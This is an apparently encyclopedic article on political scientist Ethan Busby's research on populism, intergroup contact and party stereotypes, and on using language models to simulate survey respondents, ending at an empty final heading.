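# Ethan Busby: from political psychology to research on AI and politics

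## Education and first research on populism and public opinion

Ethan C. Busby is a political psychologist at Brigham Young University (BYU) in Provo, Utah, who studies what extremism in democracies is, what encourages it and what discourages it. Political psychology is the study of how people's minds, emotions and group loyalties shape their politics. Busby began with experiments on populism, contact between social groups and the stereotypes Americans hold about party supporters. Since joining the BYU faculty in 2020, Busby has also worked with computer scientists on language models, programs that learn to write by predicting the next words in large amounts of text.

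In June 2026, BYU's pages listed Busby as an assistant professor of political science. The same rank appears in *Ethan Busby*, a profile on the site of the university's Social Science and AI Lab (SAIL), which Busby co-founded. The profile also lists the title "Research Professor", which is probably the lab's own title for its faculty and not a second appointment.

Busby has published two nearly identical accounts of this research: the department profile *Ethan Busby* and *Ethan C. Busby*, his member page at Team Populism, a research network with its site at BYU. Both list racial extremism, partisan extremism and populism as the main subjects. All three involve suspicion of an outgroup, a social group to which a person does not belong, whether that is another race, the other party or (for populists) the people in charge. Both accounts also list survey experiments among Busby's methods. In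 a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different questions or texts to see how these affect their answers. Only the department profile also lists artificial intelligence as a method. The list on the member page is presumably older, and it fits the work described below, which Busby and various co-authors did with questionnaires and random assignment.

### From Provo to Evanston

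Busby earned an undergraduate degree at BYU, then an MA and a PhD in political science at Northwestern University. According to BYU's *Three Ways to Stop Taking Polarization to the Extreme* (2022), he spent two years as an assistant professor at Clemson University after his doctorate, before returning to BYU in 2020. This suggests that he finished the doctorate in about 2018. The biographies on the BYU, SAIL and Team Populism sites don't list the dissertation's year, title or committee.

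They name no adviser either. The most likely candidate is James Druckman, a Northwestern political scientist known for experiments on framing, the practice of presenting an issue so that one side of it stands out. This is a guess, but the two have other documented ties. Druckman's *Curriculum Vitae* (2019) lists two articles with Busby, from 2017 and 2018. Druckman also began editing the Cambridge University Press series on experimental political science in 2020 (*Curriculum Vitae*, 2023), and Busby's short book on contact between groups came out in that series.

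### The championship game

The first of the two articles, *The Political Relevance of Irrelevant Events*, was a working paper in 2015 and appeared in the *Journal of Politics* in 2017. If people's political opinions shift after a shark attack or a ball game, then some of what pollsters measure has nothing to do with how anyone governs. Busby, Druckman and Fredendall set out a framework for studying such effects and then tested for them around the College Football Playoff National Championship of January 2015, in which Ohio State beat Oregon.

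Sports results suit this kind of test because they change people's moods, and no sensible voter can hold a president responsible for them. If approval of the president changes with the result, the cause is unlikely to be a reasoned judgement about policy. Busby and colleagues measured mood alongside a range of attitudes because mood is the most likely way for a game to affect opinion. They also asked how likely people were to state their views in public, and looked at how long any effect lasted, since a shift that fades within days matters much less for an election.

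The result of the game affected presidential approval. Busby and Druckman then tried to reproduce the finding in a 2018 article subtitled "A Partial Replication and Extension". The effect reappeared in only a limited set of the attitudes they measured.

Other researchers have been more skeptical that irrelevant events influence elections. In *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, Fowler and Montagnes used simulations to help separate genuine findings from false positives, and concluded that football probably does not sway elections. Busby and colleagues had urged researchers to stop picking events haphazardly, and Busby and Druckman had asked for replications on different samples. The Irish team followed this advice in a later study of Gaelic games in Ireland, *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events*. They picked a case where an effect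 ought to appear if it appears anywhere, but found no evidence of one, as they report in *Sport and politics do mix, but match results don't swing elections*, published in The Loop.

These criticisms limit what one can conclude from the 2017 study, though they do not quite address it directly. The study used a survey soon after a game to measure approval of a president, which could easily change without changing votes. The safest reading is that a game can slightly shift some opinions in some samples, and that nobody has shown it to matter much for who governs.

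### Blame and populist rhetoric

Busby's research on populism concerns a purely political influence on opinion. Populist rhetoric is political language that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. Research on it had long concentrated on leaders and parties, but Busby asked what leads ordinary citizens to use it.

In *Framing and Blame Attribution in Populist Rhetoric*, Busby, Gubler and Hawkins (2019) emphasized the role of blame, particularly blame placed on people. Blaming a bad economy on bankers is a dispositional explanation, which traces the problem to what certain people are like and what they chose to do, while blaming it on a recession abroad is a situational one. Populists need dispositional explanations because a story about a corrupt elite requires people to blame.

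In their U.S. experiment, they turned this into a short writing task. Participants picked from a list the national problem that worried them most. One group then named the groups or individuals most responsible for it, explained the choice, and wrote what should be done about them. The other group answered matching questions about the events or circumstances behind the problem. Participants asked to blame people used more populist language.

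In this design, participants name the issue themselves before random assignment, so the two groups differ only in the kind of blame the question prompts. This is the design's main advantage over having participants read a speech by a populist politician. A real speech is tied to a party and a set of policies, so if readers respond, it is hard to tell which part they responded to.

The paper appeared in March 2019, while Busby was at Clemson. Joshua Gubler later became one of Busby's partners in research on language models, but their partnership began with work on populism, before Busby's appointment at BYU.

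### Two theories of populism, 18,984 respondents

A much larger version of the experiment had already begun by the time the paper was published. Busby had joined Ryan Carlin, Kirk Hawkins and Levente Littvay in a collaboration with *The Guardian*, which was running a series on populism. Readers who finished an interactive quiz on their own populist attitudes could then take a further survey, which opened on 21 November 2018. The four researchers published the results as *Speaking populism* (2025).

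They wanted to compare two competing explanations of populism. Issue-based theories attribute populism to voters' unmet demands. On this view, populism in the Global South of the mid-twentieth century was a response to poverty and economic dependence, while in today's rich democracies it is a response to the damage done by globalization or a backlash against secular values and immigration. These theories hold that voters support populists because of their material or cultural interests, and that the rhetoric about elites just accompanies the policies.

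Ideational theories of populism start from how populists talk about politics. Scholars of this school define populism as the view that politics is a struggle between the will of the common people and a conspiring elite. They argue that this view can be combined with almost any political programme. In the United States, for example, populists of the late nineteenth century wanted the government to own key industries in transport, finance and communications, while populists of the early twenty-first have often opposed such ownership. This reversal would be very odd if populism were defined by its policies.

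Both camps expect some issues to draw more populist language than others at any given time. They part ways over how easily that language can increase. Busby and the three co-authors took issue-based theory to imply that populist habits of speech form slowly and resist change, so that a different question in a survey should do nothing. Ideational scholars think most citizens already carry populist ideas around in latent form, and that the right frame can bring them out on any issue a person cares about. (The account of framing behind this prediction comes partly from Druckman's work with Dennis Chong, which the four cite.)

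The ideational approach also predicted that a frame that invites blame would work only where a person's ideology offers a suitable group to blame. The left tends to distrust business elites, and the right tends to distrust secular intellectuals and advocates of multiculturalism. A conservative who worries about the environment, for instance, should therefore be slow to blame corporations.

The team used the blame task from 2019 with small changes, and 18,984 people in 155 countries took part. The researchers counted an answer as populist only if it mentioned both a politically powerful culprit and a good people who suffer from the problem. Research assistants, who knew neither the hypotheses nor which question each person had received, coded 4,000 answers by hand. The team then used those answers to train a classifier, a much simpler kind of program than a language model, which coded the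 remaining 14,000 or so.

The share of populist answers varied by issue, as both theories predict. Among people asked the question about circumstances, 14.4 percent of those worried about inequality still wrote something populist, compared with 4.1 percent for the cost of health care and under 3 percent for the environment, education and terrorism.

The blame question raised the share of populist answers by 7.2 percentage points overall, from about 8 percent to about 15 percent, a 90 percent increase. The difference was positive for all eleven problems offered, though it was not statistically significant for immigration or terrorism. It was also positive in fifteen of the twenty countries with the most respondents. The exceptions were the Netherlands, New Zealand, Belgium, Norway and Switzerland.

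Ideology mattered roughly as predicted. On racism, the environment and health care, the blame question increased populist language among people on the left but not among those on the right. On immigration and the decline of traditional values, it did so only on the right. When people complained about the economy or a government without direction, the question had this effect on both the left and the right.

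The data favoured the ideational theory, as the four researchers conclude. For two reasons, it is less clear how much the data should count against the rival theory.

One problem is that the task comes close to asking for the result. Naming a culprit is half of what makes an answer populist, and the treatment is a request to name one. In the blame group, 74 percent of people named a responsible actor, against 34 percent in the circumstances group. The effect looks more modest among those who named a culprit, since about 21 percent of them gave a fully populist answer in the blame group and about 24 percent did in the circumstances group. The blame question led many more people to name a culprit, but there is little sign that it made those who did any readier to speak up for a virtuous people. This comparison is rough, because people who name a culprit without being asked are probably more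 inclined to populism to begin with. The ideological pattern is harder to explain by the wording of the task, because everyone in the blame group received the same request and only some of them blamed a powerful elite.

The other reason is that the researchers tested a rather simplified version of the issue-based theory. A scholar can believe that decades of lost factory jobs drive people to populist parties and still accept that a survey question can change how someone writes for three minutes. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not contradict earlier studies of candidate choice, because they measured what people wrote and not how they would vote.

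The respondents had taken a *Guardian* quiz and then volunteered for more, and they were disproportionately male, left-wing, middle-aged and university-educated. This is a smaller problem than it looks, because random assignment still makes the comparison between the two groups fair, and the sample was large enough to include thousands of people on the right. Carlin, Busby and colleagues (2018) posted their hypotheses and methods in *A Survey Experiment on Dispositional Blame, Expressions of Populism, Respondent Self-Coding* while answers were still coming in and before they had analysed any. Their plan included a second set of treatments, which varied the messenger of the populist rhetoric, but the 2025 article covers only the blame task.

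Busby and the co-authors concluded from the results that opponents of populism can steer debate towards topics where it has less appeal, but they do not expect this to be enough because latent populist ideas are so widespread. They regard populism as a recurring product of democracy that surfaces when representation fails, and they think the better remedy is to find out what the established parties have neglected and fix it.

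## Experiments on contact between groups and on party stereotypes

While studying populism, Busby also worked on racial and partisan extremism, and each subject led to a short book. Cambridge University Press published both in 2021, the year after Busby left Clemson for BYU, but much of the research predates both jobs. Busby was testing Northwestern students for the first book in early 2017, and the survey that led to the second dates from August 2016.

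In the department profile, Busby gives no formal definition of extremism, but proposes to study it among political elites as well as ordinary citizens. Busby came closest to a criterion in October 2022, telling BYU that people can be polarized in some ways and still agree that they want democracy, and that researchers are still working out which kinds of polarization are bad for it. By this standard, refusing other groups the tolerance and recognition that democracy depends on would probably make someone an extremist, but holding strong views far from the centre would not.

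### Contact theory and its rival

Busby tested intergroup contact, an encounter between members of different social groups, as a remedy for racial hostility. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that such encounters reduce prejudice if they meet four conditions: the participants have equal status within the encounter, they collaborate instead of doing separate tasks in the same room, they have common goals so the groups are not competing, and an authority, such as a religious leader or a military officer, openly approves. He expected many other kinds of encounter to make relations worse.

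The most influential review of the research since then is by Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp, who combined more than 500 studies and concluded that contact usually reduces prejudice whether or not it meets Allport's conditions.

In *Should You Stay Away from Strangers?*, Busby (2021) gave reasons to doubt that this evidence is enough to draw conclusions about politics. Only about 5 percent of the studies in the review were experiments. In most of the others, people had chosen whom they spent time with, and those who already like a group are the most likely to mix with it. The research had also concentrated on prejudice, which does not reliably predict political support. For example, many Americans accept racial equality in principle but oppose policies meant to bring it about.

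Group threat theory, which traces prejudice to an advantaged group's fear of losing its position, predicts the opposite of Allport's result. On this view, a white American might find a Black stranger who acts as an equal more unsettling than one who seems subordinate. The two theories therefore disagree about whether equal status helps or does harm, and Busby made it the focus of the experiments.

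Busby varied status indirectly, by changing how easy a person was to talk to, because earlier researchers had treated competence and confidence as signs of status. This substitute is debatable, since someone who avoids eye contact and keeps pausing may seem low in status, but also bored, shy or rude.

### Four experiments with strangers

The first experiment took place in a laboratory at Northwestern. White students met a Black administrator, and nonwhite students met a white one. The administrator sat down next to each student, asked which state the student came from, and ticked off the student's name before the survey began. All the administrators followed the same script, but they varied their eye contact, pauses and body language to make the conversation easy or hard to follow. In a third group, the administrator only told students to start the survey.

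The survey asked students how much the federal government should do to secure fair treatment for racial minorities, whether colleges should give minorities preference in admissions, and whether they would support a demonstration for greater protection of minorities under various circumstances. The table gives the results for white students, from the online appendix to *Should You Stay Away From Strangers?*. A negative difference means less support after the easy conversation than after the hard one. The effect size is the difference divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much answers vary from person to person. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the type of conversation had no effect.

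| Question | Easy minus hard | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair treatment in criminal justice (1–7) | −0.36 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Fair treatment in education and jobs (1–7) | −0.32 | 0.16 | above 0.1 |
| Preference in college admissions (1–5) | −0.21 | 0.20 | above 0.1 |
| Demonstration on campus (1–7) | −0.53 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Demonstration that raises money for charity (1–7) | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
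| Demonstration that blocks traffic (1–7) | −0.66 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Demonstration that leads to conflict with police (1–7) | −0.03 | 0.01 | above 0.1 |

All seven differences are negative, and four are statistically significant. Nonwhite students answered much the same after either conversation. The appendix also has regressions that include the third group, covering 259 people, apparently the white students. On criminal justice, students who had barely spoken to the administrator gave almost the same answers as those who had the hard conversation, so the difference on this question came from the easy conversation reducing support for minorities.

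The students were still very sympathetic. On criminal justice, their average was about 6.2 out of 7 after the easy conversation and about 6.5 after the hard one. Group threat theory offers one explanation of the drop. Another, which assumes less hostility, is that chatting with a relaxed and capable Black administrator may have led students to conclude that Black people need less help from the government than the students had thought.

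Previous contact may also matter. In six of ten comparisons, the effect disappeared among white students who already had the most contact with Black people. Busby advises caution about this result because the sample was small and students' past contact was not randomly assigned.

For the second experiment, Busby sent Latino pollsters to Wilmette, a Chicago suburb, to interview residents at home and at train stations. The pollsters called themselves Alejandro or Alejandra. Some residents heard an accent and learned that the pollster was a recent immigrant from Mexico without U.S. citizenship. Others heard no accent and learned that the pollster's family had been American for generations.

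Only about 76 residents completed the survey. Those who met the pollster without an accent were 0.61 points less favourable to Latino influence (effect size 0.46, p = 0.06) and 0.69 points less supportive of demonstrations on behalf of immigrants (effect size 0.51, p = 0.03). The other four measures showed no clear difference.

This is weaker evidence about equal status than the laboratory study provides, because the two versions differed in the pollster's whole life story as well as in speech. Residents who had just chatted with a friendly immigrant may also have answered questions about immigrants more generously out of politeness.

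The third experiment was designed to reflect the fact that people can often avoid members of other groups in ordinary life. The 815 people in its first wave solved three word puzzles online and then read about a possible partner for the next task, a 33-year-old Black woman who had solved two of the three. They could accept her or ask for someone else. They then learned that too many people had dropped out for the task to go ahead.

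Those who accepted her were, on average, more liberal and lower in racial resentment. Only about 9 percent of those who turned her down and 5 percent of those who accepted her used racial terms to explain their choice.

In a second wave, participants watched a video of a Black woman called Eboni and imagined meeting her. In the easy version, she faced the camera and spoke naturally. In the hard version, she spoke in a monotone and paused five to seven times, for at least five seconds each. The version made no significant difference to any of the seven measures of political support, whether or not people had accepted the partner. People with colder feelings towards Black people were more likely to skip the second wave, so the experiment provides less evidence about the people whose attitudes contact is most meant to change.

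The fourth experiment combined the same two videos with a direct test of threat. Before watching, participants saw the start of a blog post, supposedly by the speaker. The text was the same for everyone, but the title was either "Why I blog as often and much as I can" or "Why white people are ruining America". Participants were later asked how they felt about Black people, how much they supported them politically, and whether gains for one group mean losses for another.

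From the four experiments, Busby concludes that brief encounters can give people a better impression of the individual they meet, but that this does not increase political support for the individual's group and can even reduce it. He also warns against applying the laboratory result too broadly. The first half of his conclusion is much better supported than the second, because the evidence for a drop in support comes mainly from students at one university and a few dozen suburban residents, and the larger online experiment found no effect in either direction.

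### How the result fits with newer reviews

Reviews of contact experiments have become less favourable since Pettigrew and Tropp found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, combined 41 experiments with 39,623 participants in 23 countries. In every experiment, the researchers publicly registered their main outcomes before analysing the results. This guards against the tendency for studies that find nothing to go unpublished, and against researchers with many measures emphasizing the ones that worked.

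The average effect of contact in these experiments was 0.08 standard deviations, equivalent to a shift from 50 to 54 percent on a yes-or-no question. Interventions that combined contact with something else, such as job training, did slightly better, at 0.13. In-person contact that met all four of Allport's conditions was no more effective than other contact. It also had a larger effect on attitudes and behaviour towards the people participants had met than towards the outgroup as a whole, which is similar to what Busby found.

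On equal status, though, Lowe's results support Busby less. When experimenters randomly varied one of Allport's conditions, contact tended to work better when that condition was met. None of the 41 experiments studied race relations in the United States, so Busby's case could be an exception. But drops of 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations after a few minutes of conversation look suspiciously large next to an average of 0.08. Small studies often overestimate the effects they detect, whether discouraging or hopeful.

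A few minutes with a stranger is also a small amount of contact. The median length of contact in Lowe's review was an hour, and one programme in the Norwegian military involved more than a thousand hours. Busby chose to study short encounters because they are common, but the results provide little evidence about classmates or colleagues who see each other for months.

### Four words for each party

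Busby's work on parties begins a step earlier, with the picture people have of a group before they meet anyone from it. Rothschild, Howat and colleagues (2019), in *Pigeonholing Partisans*, asked people to write down four words that typically describe supporters of the Democratic Party, and four for the Republican Party. Busby was one of the four authors. Their respondents in 2016 were undergraduates, online workers and a national sample of 861 people. (Busby and other colleagues later reused the four-word answers to test GPT-3, an early language model.)

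An open question like this lets people say what comes to mind instead of choosing from a researcher's list. The team analysed the answers with a structural topic model, a statistical method that finds words that often occur together in the same person's answers. The researchers then read the clusters of words and decided what each was about.

Some answers concerned personal traits, such as honesty or greed. Others named social groups that people associate with a party, such as Christians or union members, or political issues, such as taxes and abortion. Many people mixed these. Those who thought mainly in terms of traits were far more polarized, in that they disliked the other party more and saw a wider ideological gap between the two. The link between traits and polarization hardly changed with how favourable or unfavourable the words for the other party were, which suggests that it doesn't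 arise just because hostile people use insults and insults are trait words.

*The Partisan Next Door* (Busby, Howat and colleagues), published in September 2021, used experiments as well as surveys and described three ways of seeing a party: as a tribe of its own, as a coalition of other tribes, or as a vehicle for political issues. People who held trait-based stereotypes tended to be the most polarized, while thinking about issues reduced polarization. Busby and his three coauthors therefore recommend "responsible partisanship", in which people stay partisan but argue about priorities instead of identity. They do not ask people to play down the differences between the parties.

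A study by Myers (2023), a political scientist who has since worked with Busby, casts doubt on this remedy. Myers surveyed 2,909 people and used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary several attributes at once to see how much each one matters. Issue positions and ideological labels were more central to party stereotypes than social groups or traits were. People whose stereotypes centred on issues or ideology were also more polarized, including in how much they disliked the other side.

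The difference in method may explain part of the disagreement, because the words that first come to mind when someone thinks of Republicans may not be the facts that person would use to identify one. But the case for responsible partisanship depends on issue-based thinking being less hostile, and Myers found the reverse. Until someone uses both measures on the same people, it is hard to be confident that talking more about issues would reduce partisan hostility.

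In *Changing stereotypes of partisans in the Trump Era*, Busby, Howat and Myers (2023) examined whether the stereotypes had changed during Donald Trump's presidency. They asked 1,200 people the four-word question in 2021 and compared the answers with those of the 861 people from 2016. Trait words had become more common, and words about groups and issues less common.

Part of this growth came from people praising their own party. The largest change the researchers describe was among Republicans, who in 2021 drew more on a cluster of words such as "honest", "loyal" and "patriot" to describe their own party. The cluster's share of their answers rose by about 26 percentage points. Among Democrats, the share for words such as "caring" and "open" rose by about 8 points.

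The two surveys came from different companies, and the share of people giving insincere answers rose from 1.4 to 5.6 percent. But the pattern held after reweighting both samples to match the census and after sorting the words by hand. The shift is therefore probably real, although two surveys five years apart cannot show that Trump caused it.

### Listening without agreeing

In the October 2022 interview with BYU, Busby advised people to admit that they differ from supporters of the other party, but to think of the differences as political instead of treating opponents as a separate and almost genetically different kind of person. This advice follows directly from *The Partisan Next Door* and is open to the same objection from Myers's data.

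Busby thought the main harm of social media was that it distorts people's picture of the public, because those who post about politics tend to be the most strongly motivated. He did not regard it as the source of polarization, which existed long before social media. He suggested that people use it to get to know others who are unlike them.

Busby's last piece of advice was to listen before talking. Busby said that you can think opponents are fundamentally wrong about an issue and still "make them feel like you've heard them", and that people who feel understood handle conflict better. The contact experiments suggest that listening may not do much more than this, since a pleasant conversation improved people's view of the person but not their support for the group. But a Democrat who listens to a Republican can still oppose Republican policies and the conversation can have done some good.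 The stereotype studies did not test whether listening helps in this way. Busby and several computer scientists later built the idea into a chat assistant for political arguments.

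## Simulating survey respondents with a language model

### Six researchers at BYU

OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and by September 2022 Busby and five colleagues had used it to imitate thousands of survey respondents. There is no published account of how the six met, but a grant application and the lab's pages show what most of them brought to the project.

Three of the six researchers were political scientists. Busby and Joshua Gubler had already written about populism together, and Gubler also worked on ways to reduce prejudice. Lisa Argyle combined political psychology with computational methods. (She has since moved to Purdue University, but BYU's Social Science and AI Lab still lists her on its research team.) The other three were computer scientists. David Wingate had done postdoctoral work at MIT on artificial intelligence and computational models of human thought,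 Nancy Fulda ran her own lab, and Christopher Rytting was a doctoral student. Busby also contributed data, the four-word descriptions of Democrats and Republicans that he had helped to collect.

*Acquisition of the LanguageLens for Large-Scale Language Modeling* is Wingate's application to the National Science Foundation for shared equipment to train large models. Fulda, Gubler, Argyle and Busby were fellow investigators. The application probably dates from around the end of 2021, since it cites download figures from October of that year. The investigators wrote that they wanted the equipment because companies were increasingly reluctant to release their models, which left academics unable to study them from the inside.

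In describing the core project, "Harnessing Algorithmic Fidelity", the applicants suggested that a good enough model could stand in for polls at low cost, predict how hate communities would react to appeals for empathy, and let therapists rehearse appointments. The team's later papers are much more cautious. The foundation's public archive lists the team's main article under award 2141680, but the application has no award number, so the award may have paid for something other than the equipment.

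### From a backstory to an answer

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) argued that a language model contains many biases, some for a group and some against it, because different kinds of people wrote its training text. Critics often complained that models reproduce the racism, sexism and other biases of those people, but most treated this bias as a single property of a model. If the team is right, a researcher who describes a particular kind of person to the model should get the answers typical of such people.

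The technique works because a language model's prediction of the next word depends on the words before it, so changing the opening text changes what follows. For example, "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat".

The team turned each survey respondent's answers into a short first-person backstory, which they used as the opening text for GPT-3. One backstory describes a young, white, upper-class man who is conservative and a strong Republican. It stops mid-sentence, just before he lists four words that typically describe Democrats. GPT-3 continued with "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". The team called the resulting set of imaginary people a silicon sample.

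Using real people's backgrounds also corrects a problem of proportion, because the people who write most of the text on the internet are not a cross-section of voters. If V is a vote and B is a backstory, the overall chance of a vote is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

where the sum runs over all the backstories. P(V | B) is the chance that someone with a given backstory votes that way, and P(B) is how common the backstory is. The team took P(V | B) from GPT-3 and P(B) from a nationally representative survey.

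Suppose the model gives regular churchgoers a 70 percent chance of voting Republican and everyone else a 30 percent chance. If churchgoers wrote 20 percent of the training text, the model's overall estimate would be 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 38 percent. If they make up 40 percent of real voters, the corrected estimate would be 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 46 percent.

The correction does not fix errors in P(V | B). If 80 percent of the churchgoers in this example actually vote Republican, the true figure is 50 percent, but the estimate stays at 46. The method is therefore only as accurate as the model's representation of each group. The team calls this accuracy "algorithmic fidelity", meaning how closely the links between ideas, attitudes and backgrounds in a model's output match those in real human groups.

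They proposed four criteria for it:

- **Social science Turing test:** people cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
- **Backward continuity:** a reader can work out key parts of the backstory from the answer.
- **Forward continuity:** the answer follows naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content.
- **Pattern correspondence:** ideas, backgrounds and behaviour go together in the simulated data as they do in human data.

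The team set no numerical thresholds because, they argued, the right statistic depends on the data and the discipline. They asked instead for repeated support across different datasets, measures and groups. This was reasonable for a first paper, but it left open how closely simulated responses must match human ones, and most of the later dispute has been about that.

### Word lists, votes and a twelfth question

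The journal *Political Analysis* published the final version of Argyle, Busby and colleagues' *Out of One, Many* in February 2023. It contains three studies, and the first test uses the four-word lists. The team hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 lists, some written by humans and some by GPT-3. The judges thought that a human had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's, a difference that chance could easily explain. They found personality traits in 72.6 percent of the human lists and 66.8 percent of GPT-3's, and rated about 39 percent of the human lists and 40 percent of GPT-3's as extreme.

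The judges also guessed each writer's party. They were right 59.5 percent of the time for human lists and 52.2 percent for GPT-3's. Random guessing among Republican, Democrat and independent would be right 33 percent of the time. So GPT-3's lists carried information about the backstory, but less than human lists did.

A judge can tell little from four words, so this is a fairly easy Turing test to pass. Some of the match may also come from GPT-3 copying words from the backstory. In one published example, the backstory describes a conservative white man, and GPT-3 describes Republicans as "Conservative", "Male", "White (or Caucasian)" and "Christian".

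In the voting study, the team used data from the 2012, 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. The backstories covered race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, churchgoing and whether the person discussed politics. For 2012 and 2016 they also included state of residence and feelings about the flag. GPT-3 then completed a sentence about whom the person had voted for.

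The table compares the language model's answers with what the real respondents reported. A tetrachoric correlation estimates how strongly two yes-or-no measures would be related if each reflected an underlying continuous scale. A value of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Group | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 | Same vote in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 89% |
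| Strong partisans | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Weak partisans | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 82% |
| Moderates | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 77% |
| Pure independents | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 53% |

The result for 2020 is notable because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the model could not have read about that election. But the backstories included each person's party and ideology, and anyone who knows that a voter is a strong Republican can guess the vote. For pure independents, whose votes can't be guessed from party, GPT-3 did little better than chance in 2020. The team anticipated this objection and argued that independents are hard for anyone to predict because they know and care the least about politics. That is true, but the high overall correlations still come mostly from voters who are easy to predict.

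GPT-3's averages were less impressive than its correlations. It put Trump's share of the two-party vote in 2020 at 47.2 percent, compared with 41.2 percent among the ANES respondents it was imitating. It underestimated the Republican share by 1.3 points in 2012 and 4.5 points in 2016.

In the last and most demanding study, the team gave GPT-3 a person's real answers to eleven questions from the 2016 ANES, laid out as an interview, and had it predict the twelfth. They checked whether each pair of questions was as closely related in the simulated data as in the human data, using Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. The mean difference was −0.026 in the preprint (the journal prints it without the minus sign). This is close to zero, but it does not show that every pair matched, because positive and negative differences cancel in a mean. The team reported that some pairs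 matched more closely than others.

### Busby on replacing people

The word-list study cost $29 in GPT-3 fees. The team recommended silicon samples mainly for work before a survey, such as trying out question wording or finding relationships worth testing on people. But they also made the much stronger claim that models could be useful "in the absence of human data".

They warned that the same models could help someone target groups for misinformation, manipulation or fraud. They expected private actors to do this eventually, and called for clear ethical standards and open research to help prevent abuse.

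In public, Busby took the more modest view that surveys of artificial personas should not replace surveys of real people. "It's not replacing humans, but it is helping us more effectively study people", he said in BYU's *Can AI predict how you'll vote in the next election?* (2023). He also said that academics and other experts needed to agree on ethical limits.

In The Daily Universe's *BYU study suggests AI can predict election outcomes*, his colleague Wingate said the team was working hard to find out how far models could replace humans in surveys, which might help with taboo subjects such as racism. But Argyle, another colleague, doubted that major polling firms would switch to purely synthetic polls and was unsure how well GPT-3 would work outside national elections.

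The team also tried a use that fits Busby's description better. *Towards Coding Social Science Datasets with Language Models* (Rytting, Sorensen and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3 with human coders at sorting open-ended texts into categories. The team found the results encouraging across several subjects and coding schemes. In this use, people still supply the opinions and the model only labels them, as research assistants had done by hand in Busby's work on populism.

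### Too little disagreement

James Bisbee and four other political scientists published a detailed criticism of simulated respondents in 2024, also in *Political Analysis*. They had ChatGPT play 7,530 real ANES respondents, thirty times each, and rate sixteen groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings all fell within one standard deviation of the human averages, and the groups came out in roughly the right order.

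However, the answers ChatGPT simulated varied much less than those of real people with similar backgrounds. The simulated partisans were also too hostile, and their ratings of parties and ideological groups were off by 10 to 20 points.

Researchers need to know how much people's answers vary to decide how many people to survey. Bisbee and co-authors gave the example of a study to detect whether hostility between the parties has grown since 2012. The simulated data implied that 33 partisans would be enough, but the human data implied almost ten times as many, so a study planned from the simulation would have been far too small to detect the change.

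The simulated relationships between variables were also unreliable. Bisbee's team estimated how traits such as age, race and income were related to feelings towards each group. In 48 percent of cases, the simulated estimate differed significantly from the human one, and about a third of those estimates had the opposite sign.

The results also depended on what the persona included and when the prompt was run. When the researchers left politics out of the persona, errors grew sharply for politically charged groups such as the parties and Muslims. When they ran the same prompt in April 2023 and again in July, the coldest ratings had become warmer and the warmest somewhat colder. OpenAI had updated the model in between, and because nobody outside the company could tell what had changed, the earlier data could not be properly reproduced.

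The criticism counts against using simulations to plan studies of people, the use the BYU team had recommended most. It does not refute the 2022 results, because Bisbee's team used a different model and asked about feelings instead of votes.

### The team's reply

One possible explanation is that ChatGPT is a different kind of model from the early GPT-3. Developers put most chat models through a second stage of training, called alignment, which uses human guidance to teach them to follow instructions and avoid offensive output. This is useful in an assistant, but a survey researcher may need the model to simulate bigoted respondents realistically.

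Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, including Busby, tested this in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (2025), using six open models, each in an aligned and an unaligned version. They gave each model a persona with an attitude towards some group and asked for its opinion of that group. With identical prompts, the aligned models moralized in about 40 percent of answers and the unaligned ones in about 1 percent. The aligned models also spoke as an AI assistant in two-thirds of answers, which fell to just under a quarter when they were explicitly instructed not to.

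Even with that instruction, only about 9 percent of the aligned models' answers contained anything negative about the group, compared with about a third of the unaligned models' answers. A third of the personas were supposed to dislike the group.

The team then repeated the four-word study with the backgrounds of 1,322 real respondents. They dropped both versions of one model because it usually produced a single word. Among the other ten, alignment made the lists more positive and less extreme. It brought the lists closer to human answers on some measures, such as mentions of social groups, and moved them further away on others.

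This only partly answers Bisbee, because although alignment clearly distorts simulated opinion, the unaligned models did not match people well either. Lyman and colleagues acknowledge "only limited correspondence" with human responses on the same task that had gone well with GPT-3. They urge readers not to condemn the method as a whole, because they chose models and prompts to isolate the effect of alignment, not to get the best simulation. They also point to better results elsewhere, including a study by Hewitt and others in which GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the results of 476 experimental treatments.

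Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) replied more generally in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* that the rival studies had measured different things. Their own work had looked at averages and at links between backgrounds and attitudes, while Bisbee's team had focused on variation. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

They also argued that one success shows that a model can do a task, but one failure may have several causes. The task may be beyond all language models or only the one tested, alignment may have interfered, or the prompt may have been poor. A critic who blames language models in general has to rule out the other explanations.

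The logic is sound, but it could make silicon sampling almost impossible to refute, because researchers can always try another prompt. Argyle and colleagues saw this danger and warned against wasting effort on improvements that may never come. As their main safeguard, they recommend that researchers validate the model in every study and not rely on someone else's success with a similar task. They also recommend that researchers register in advance either the evidence that the model is good enough or the standard it will have to meet.

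This goes well beyond the 2022 paper, which set no thresholds. For simulating a range of opinion, Lyman and colleagues recommend collecting at least a small human sample for comparison. That gives up much of the method's appeal, because surveying people costs more than the $29 simulation.

### Simulated respondents in 2026

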